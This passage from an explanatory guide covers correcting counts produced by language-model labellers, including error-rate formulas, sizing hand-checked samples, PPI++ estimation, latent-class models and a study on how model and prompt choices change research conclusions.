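The formula corrects the total, but it does not show which 190 flags are right. It also works only if the error rates hold for the contracts being counted. If the researcher measured them on clean, recent contracts and the collection consists of old scans, the corrected share will be wrong.

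Mistakes in the gold labels also carry over into the corrected figure. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a model labelled 23.3% of posts "Educational". The correction lowered this to 19.5% when it used the agreed gold labels. The corrected figure was 12.7% with one annotator's labels alone and 24.0% with the other's.

When a label is rare, the specificity has to be estimated very precisely. If the researcher in the contract example estimated it at 96% instead of 95%, the formula would give 3.1%, and an estimate of 94% would give 0.9%. Errors in the sensitivity estimate matter much less. A sensitivity estimate of 85% would still give about 2.3%.

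*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, reports that the corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in 1,000 is a true case, unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only within a small group of reports where such cases were far more common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that the formula also fails if the model never uses a label. Tekin's RoBERTa never applied the source code escrow label, and no formula can recover the true number of those clauses from a count of zero.

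### How large a hand-checked sample must be

Finding no errors in a random sample only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random items is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1% and 300 items, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 items therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At this confidence level, the upper limit is approximately $3/n$.

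Suppose a lawyer reads 300 of the 9,320 unflagged contracts and finds no missed clause. Up to 1% of the unflagged contracts, or about 93, could still contain one. The labeller's recall could then be as low as 67% (190 / (190 + 93)), although its true recall in this example is 95%.

Random samples of the whole collection are even less informative about a rare label. Among 300 random contracts, only about six would contain the clause. If the model found all six, its true recall could still be as low as 61%. Showing that recall is at least 95% takes about 60 contracts with the clause and no misses, which would mean reading about 3,000 random contracts.

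Sampling flagged and unflagged contracts separately, then weighting each group's results by its size, takes less work than sampling them together. Every rare label needs its own sample, because good results on governing law do not show how well a model finds source code escrow.

Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point also requires reading about 1,800 contracts without the clause. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 hand-labelled answers for each group it compared, and concluded that these were too few to give a precise corrected rate.

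### Combining a few gold labels with many model labels

Another approach starts from the hand-labelled sample and uses the model's labels to adjust it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes one version, called PPI++:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{gold share in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{model share overall} - \text{model share in sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to reduce random error. Suppose lawyers find the clause in 2.3% of 1,000 random contracts. The model flags 7.8% of those same contracts but only 6.8% of the full 10,000, so the sample probably contains slightly more of these clauses than the full set. With the error rates above, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.28, which lowers the estimate to 2.3% + 0.28 × (6.8% − 7.8%), or about 2.0%.

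This method needs a random sample from the same collection, but not separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The benefit is modest when false alarms are common. In this example, the model's labels reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a quarter, about as much as hand-labelling a third more contracts would.

Zhang and Martinez tried to estimate error rates without gold labels by using a *latent-class model*, which treats the true labels as unknown and infers their frequency and the error rates from the pattern of repeated answers. The standard version assumes that runs are independent. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings because it counted consistent answers as evidence of accuracy. Adding a parameter for the correlation between runs helped considerably. On the balanced test set, the new version's 95% intervals contained the true share of right answers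 about 90% of the time.

The improved version still did poorly when the language model accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. In the settings where the model did better than chance, adding gold labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. That overstates the gain to expect from an ordinary random sample, because Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers. The gold labels also didn't show which of the remaining items were right. A few gold labels can therefore correct a statistic about court decisions, but not the individual entries in a citator.

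### When the choice of model changes the conclusion

Researchers often want to compare groups, such as two courts that impose driving bans, and a corrected total is not enough for that. If a model misses more bans in one court's judgments because that court words them differently, the errors can create a false difference between the courts or hide a real one.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

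The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Even a highly accurate model and prompt, with an F1 of 0.96 on one task, led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time.

A researcher could also often get a desired result by trying several combinations of model and prompt and reporting only one. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses. When there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases.

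These rates probably overstate the danger today. The best model in the study was GPT-4o, and newer models should make fewer labelling errors. The study also counts a conclusion as wrong if a borderline result crosses the usual threshold for statistical significance, even if the estimated difference barely changes.

Baumann and colleagues also tested two methods that use human labels to correct for errors in model labels, *design-based supervised learning* and *confidence-driven inference*. With as few as 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%. But the two methods missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences than simply mixing human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average, though about 20% of conclusions were still wrong.

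The study recommends that researchers choose their models, prompts and statistical tests before labelling, and report every combination they try. In a comparison of driving bans, readers could then see whether the difference between the courts depends on which model labelled the judgments.
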